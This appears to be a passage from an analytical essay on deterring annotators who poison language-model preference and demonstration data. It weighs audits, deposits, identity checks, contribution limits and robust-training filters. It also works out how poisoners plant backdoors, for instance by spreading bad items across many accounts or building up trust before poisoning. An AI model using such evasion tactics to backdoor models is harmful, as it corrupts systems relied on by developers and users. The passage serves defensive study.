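The claim about honest work holds best for backdoors. Suppose an annotator judges 10,000 comparisons and lies on 250 of them. If careful answers are right 90% of the time, the annotator's accuracy falls to about 88%, and their chance of getting at least eight of ten golden questions right falls from 93% to 89%. That chance doesn't fall at all if the annotator lies only on prompts that contain the trigger and none of the golden questions contain it.

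The claim is weaker for attacks that need a lot of bad data. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the chatbot's backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. An annotator who supplied a tenth of the dataset would have to lie on half their items to reach 5%, and a short test would probably expose them.

Peer scores penalise lies, but not by much. In the earlier example, at $1.59 a point, marking a dangerous answer "safe" cost the annotator about $1.02, so 250 such lies would cost about $255. Zhang and colleagues warn that detecting people who do the work and then choose when to cheat may require checking many answers against known ones.

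Careful work costs a poisoner little, mainly because the buyer pays for it. At a minute each, 10,000 comparisons take 167 hours. A poisoner who earns $12 an hour for this work but could earn $50 elsewhere gives up about $6,300, which would stop a prankster but not a company. Expert demonstrations are harder to fake because the poisoner needs real expertise. Checking credentials may therefore keep out more poisoners than a quality bonus, which pays a careful poisoner extra.

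### The deterrence condition

A poisoner who cares only about gains and losses will be deterred if:

chance of being caught × what the poisoner loses > outside gain

This resembles the bonus condition for careless workers, except that the buyer doesn't know the outside gain and can't change it.

Suppose the attack needs 250 bad items, the number that sufficed in the gibberish experiments, and the buyer audits a random 2% of all items. If reviewers recognise every bad item they audit, each bad item has a 2% chance of exposing the poisoner. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^250, or 99%. If reviewers recognise only one in twenty of the bad items they audit, the chance per item falls to 0.1% and the overall chance to 22%.

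The poisoner can also spread the items over many accounts. With one bad item in each of 250 accounts, even perfect reviewers would catch only about five accounts, leaving about 245 bad items in the data. The table shows how much the poisoner must stand to lose on each account if the attack is worth $100,000.

| Accounts | Bad items recognised when audited | Result of the audit | Loss needed per account |
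|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 99% chance of being caught | $101,000 |
| 1 | One in 20 | 22% chance of being caught | $452,000 |
| 250 | All | About 5 accounts caught | $20,000 |
| 250 | One in 20 | 0.25 accounts caught on average | $400,000 |

These figures assume that the poisoner keeps the $100,000 even if caught, because the model has already been trained. If the buyer catches the poisoner before training and deletes everything from the account, the poisoner loses the $100,000 as well. With one account and perfect reviewers, the attack succeeds only 0.6% of the time and is worth $640 on average, so a possible loss of about $650 is enough to deter it. If reviewers recognise only one bad item in twenty, the possible loss has to be about $352,000. A buyer therefore gains more from catching bad items early than from raising the penalty.

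Harsh penalties also endanger honest people. Suppose reviewers mistake one honest item in a thousand for poison, and a single suspicious item triggers a penalty. If an honest annotator submitted 10,000 items and about 200 were audited, the annotator would have an 18% chance of being falsely accused. A second reviewer could prevent many of these mistakes, at extra cost.

### Deposits, delayed pay and secure jobs

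A deposit that the buyer keeps if it finds poison gives a poisoner more to lose. But the $20,000 in the table is about 46 weeks' income for the median worker in the union's survey, who earned $435 a week. Requiring a deposit that large might exclude careful but poor annotators without stopping a well-funded attacker.

Deposits are more practical for whole datasets. A buyer could hold back part of the payment to a hospital or publisher until it has tested a model trained on the data. The seller would need protection against a buyer who invents a problem to avoid paying.

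With delayed payment, workers build up a deposit out of their wages. Two weeks of the median worker's pay comes to $870. This would be enough to deter poisoning in the best case above, with one account, perfect reviewers and an audit before training, but not in the other cases. The delay would also hurt people with no savings. Delaying only the bonus would hurt them less, but it would also be a weaker deterrent.

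Secure, decently paid work could help against bribery. Suppose an outsider offers an annotator $5,000 to poison data, with a 22% chance of being caught. The median worker would earn about $22,600 over a full year. If being caught means losing a year's income, the expected loss is about $5,000, so the bribe is hardly worth taking. If the project ends next week anyway, the worker has only a week's pay to lose, and the expected loss is less than $100. Abrupt dismissals like those at Scale AI may therefore make bribery easier, although nobody seems to have tested this.

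### Identity checks, contribution limits and records

Verifying contributors' identities could force a poisoner to use one account instead of 250, which would make an audit far more effective. It also allows penalties outside the contract, such as a lawsuit, that someone using a false name might escape.

A single check at sign-up is not enough when people rent out accounts. Repeated checks would make renting harder, but they would also increase surveillance and exclude honest people without suitable documents. They can't stop a poisoner who uses their real name and has a clean record.

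Limiting how much each person can contribute works best against attacks that need a large share of the data. Suppose nobody may supply more than 1% of a buyer's comparisons. To poison 5% of them, an attacker would need at least five accounts giving false answers to every item, and golden questions would expose them. Accounts that give false answers to only one item in ten would be harder to spot, but the attacker would need 50 of them.

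The same limit would do little to protect written demonstrations, since Souly and colleagues needed at most 90 bad ones for GPT-3.5's German backdoor. To keep each person below 90 demonstrations in a dataset of 100,000, the buyer would have to hire more than 1,100 people, and each would soon run out of work. Hiring that many people would also give a poisoner more chances to get in and leave the buyer with less work to judge each person by.

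Other measures against poisoning hardly work without records of who supplied each item, though the records alone don't stop it. If an audit finds one bad item, the buyer can use the records to review or remove everything else from that account. If the problem appears only after training, the buyer can use them to identify which data to leave out next time. The records put annotators' privacy at risk, especially if their names are attached to judgments about politics or religion. A platform could reduce this risk by giving the buyer a code for each person and keeping the names itself.

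### Annotators with views to promote

Some annotators may want to change the model without harming it. For example, someone who prefers cautious answers might exaggerate that preference to outweigh colleagues who don't share it, and may see this as persuasion rather than sabotage.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, try to prevent exaggeration by controlling influence instead of pay. In their model, each annotator states the probability that the first of two answers is better, and the developer takes a weighted average. Later, the developer learns from users which answer was in fact better. It then updates each annotator's weight:

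new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

α controls how fast inaccurate annotators lose influence. Suppose an annotator is 70% sure that the first answer is better. Stating 70% gives an average squared error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30. If α is 0.1 and every comparison is like this one, an honest annotator has about 2.5 times the weight of an exaggerating one after 100 rounds.

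Hao and Duan prove that, under their weighting rule, honesty gives annotators the most influence over time. They also measure how much worse the weighted average does than the best single annotator. This gap, averaged over T rounds, shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√T. It doesn't shrink if the developer uses a plain average or the median. They tested the rule only on simulated annotators with randomly generated preferences.

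The proof depends on two strong assumptions. It assumes that users eventually reveal the right answer, which is doubtful for questions of taste. It also assumes that annotators want as much weight as possible and don't care what they use it for. A patient poisoner could be accurate for months to build up weight and then use it on a few items, so the rule could even make a backdoor easier to plant.

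*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that annotators care about how the finished model behaves. In one of its examples, two annotators value different qualities, say detail for the first and caution for the second. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and zero on caution. If both annotators are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developer trains the model to give A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The lie raises the first annotator's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces the second's from 0.5 to zero.

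In the worst case, one such annotator can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. But removing every incentive to lie can also greatly reduce the model's benefit to the group. The paper proves that with k annotators, any method that does so can produce a model k times worse for the group than the best one. With ten annotators, the group might get only a tenth of the possible benefit.

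The proof uses a 1970s theorem about voting. A voting rule that never rewards lying must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one annotator is bad for the others if they want something different, and two fixed options may both be useless to everyone.

To avoid this, the paper's method allows a small incentive to lie and uses medians. The developer estimates how much each annotator values each feature of an answer, then takes the median across annotators for each feature. Suppose five annotators' values for caution are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the last annotator claims 9 instead of 0.9, the average rises from 0.52 to 2.14, but the median stays at 0.5. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

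The median works here but fails in Hao and Duan's model because the annotators in the two settings want different things. There, annotators gain influence when the developer uses their number, so they all try to guess where the median will be. Someone who cares about the result has less reason to guess the median.

The accuracy lost by using medians is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

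where d is the number of features, k the number of annotators and n the number of comparisons each one makes. This leaves out smaller factors and one for how well the comparisons cover the answers that matter. The first term shrinks as the buyer hires more people, but the second grows. Keeping the second term constant while doubling the number of annotators takes four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

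The result also requires that rewards be a weighted sum of known features, that each annotator's comparisons cover a wide range of possible behaviour, and that the developer can adjust each feature independently. The last condition fails if, for example, more detail always makes an answer longer. In principle, medians could also block a single poisoner's backdoor, since nobody else would value harmful answers after the trigger. But the developer would have to know the trigger in advance to include it among the features.

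### Peer prediction with saboteurs

Saboteurs can also make honest work less rewarding for others. If annotators' scores depend on the answers of colleagues who lie on purpose, honest work may no longer pay best. *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) studies groups in which most people respond to pay but some ignore it and coordinate their answers to cause trouble.

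Their simplest rule compares each annotator with one randomly chosen colleague and pays for the information their answers share. Honest work then pays the most, up to an error of about four times the saboteurs' share of the group. In the earlier safe/unsafe example, careful work scored 0.115. If saboteurs make up 2.9% of the group, the error could be as large as that score, so the theorem no longer guarantees that careful work pays more than clicking blindly. Careful work may still pay more in practice, since the theorem covers the worst case.

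A more elaborate rule uses an algorithm that estimates normal patterns of agreement even when some people's answers are false. Its error shrinks towards zero as the numbers of annotators and items grow, but the proof holds only if at most one person in 900 is a saboteur. For a related rule, used when each item has a correct answer, the limit is one in 2,700 or lower. These limits come from the estimation algorithm, so a better algorithm would raise them.

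*Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) gives a much higher limit for people who submit trained classifiers instead of labels. If the honest classifiers are as accurate as possible, contributors still earn more by being honest as long as saboteurs make up less than half of the group. The limit falls as the honest classifiers get worse. For example, if the best possible classifier mislabels 5% of the items in each of two categories and the honest ones mislabel 20%, the limit is 40%. These limits are probably higher than one in 900 partly because this result assumes the other well-meaning contributors are honest, while Schoenebeck and colleagues also want honesty to pay more than other arrangements the group could settle on.

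Both results show when honest people still have reason to be honest, but neither keeps poison out of the training data. Schoenebeck and colleagues leave detecting and punishing saboteurs to future work. A poisoner who answers honestly on nearly every item would hardly affect anyone else's pay.

### Filtering and robust training

Buyers can't rely on pay to keep poison out, so they also need ways to find it or limit its effect. Yang and colleagues tested their method, which removes the comparisons that could do the most damage if reversed. They reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons and measured how far the trained model's choices moved from those of a model trained on the original labels. When the attack reversed exactly the most damaging comparisons, removing them cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018.

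The method did much less against an attacker who chose labels to push the model towards a target. An ordinary penalty for moving too far from the starting model left a distance of 0.130, and also removing comparisons reduced it only to 0.118. Yang and colleagues describe the 30% rate as a severe test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. In tests with fewer reversed labels, versions of the defence that included the penalty sometimes did more harm than the attack. The guarantee fails if the buyer underestimates the number of reversed labels.

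*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives full weight to comparisons that fit what the model has learned from the rest of the data and adjusts those that contradict it. With 10% to 30% of labels reversed, the resulting model's answers were preferred to those of a model trained in the standard way on clean labels. But honest dissenters also contradict the rest of the data, so the method might weaken their influence. It could also miss a backdoor if no honest comparison contains the trigger. The paper notes that having only one judgment per comparison limits what any method can recover. Paying a second person to judge some of the same items may therefore help more than paying the first person a larger bonus.

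*GradSentry* (2026) filters written demonstrations by measuring the change that each example would make to the model during training. This change tended to be spread more evenly over many directions for poisoned examples, so the filter could remove them without making the model worse at its ordinary tasks. It worked against several kinds of attack and with different shares of poison. However, it needs a separate calculation for every example, which can take a lot of memory, and the experiments covered only training on demonstrations. Filters can also fail completely. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found a subtle kind of poison that survived all 11 data-level defences tested, and recommends combining records of where data came from with audits of both the dataset and the finished model.

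Even an imperfect filter can make deterrence much stronger if the buyer uses it to choose which items to audit. Suppose the buyer still audits only 2% of items, but picks the most suspicious ones, and these include half of the 250 bad items. If all the bad items came from one account and reviewers recognise one in twenty of those they check, the chance of catching the poisoner rises from 22% with random audits to 99.8%. If the items came from 250 accounts, reviewers would catch only about six accounts. Perfect reviewers would remove 125 bad items, compared with about five in a random audit, but the other 125 would still reach the training data.
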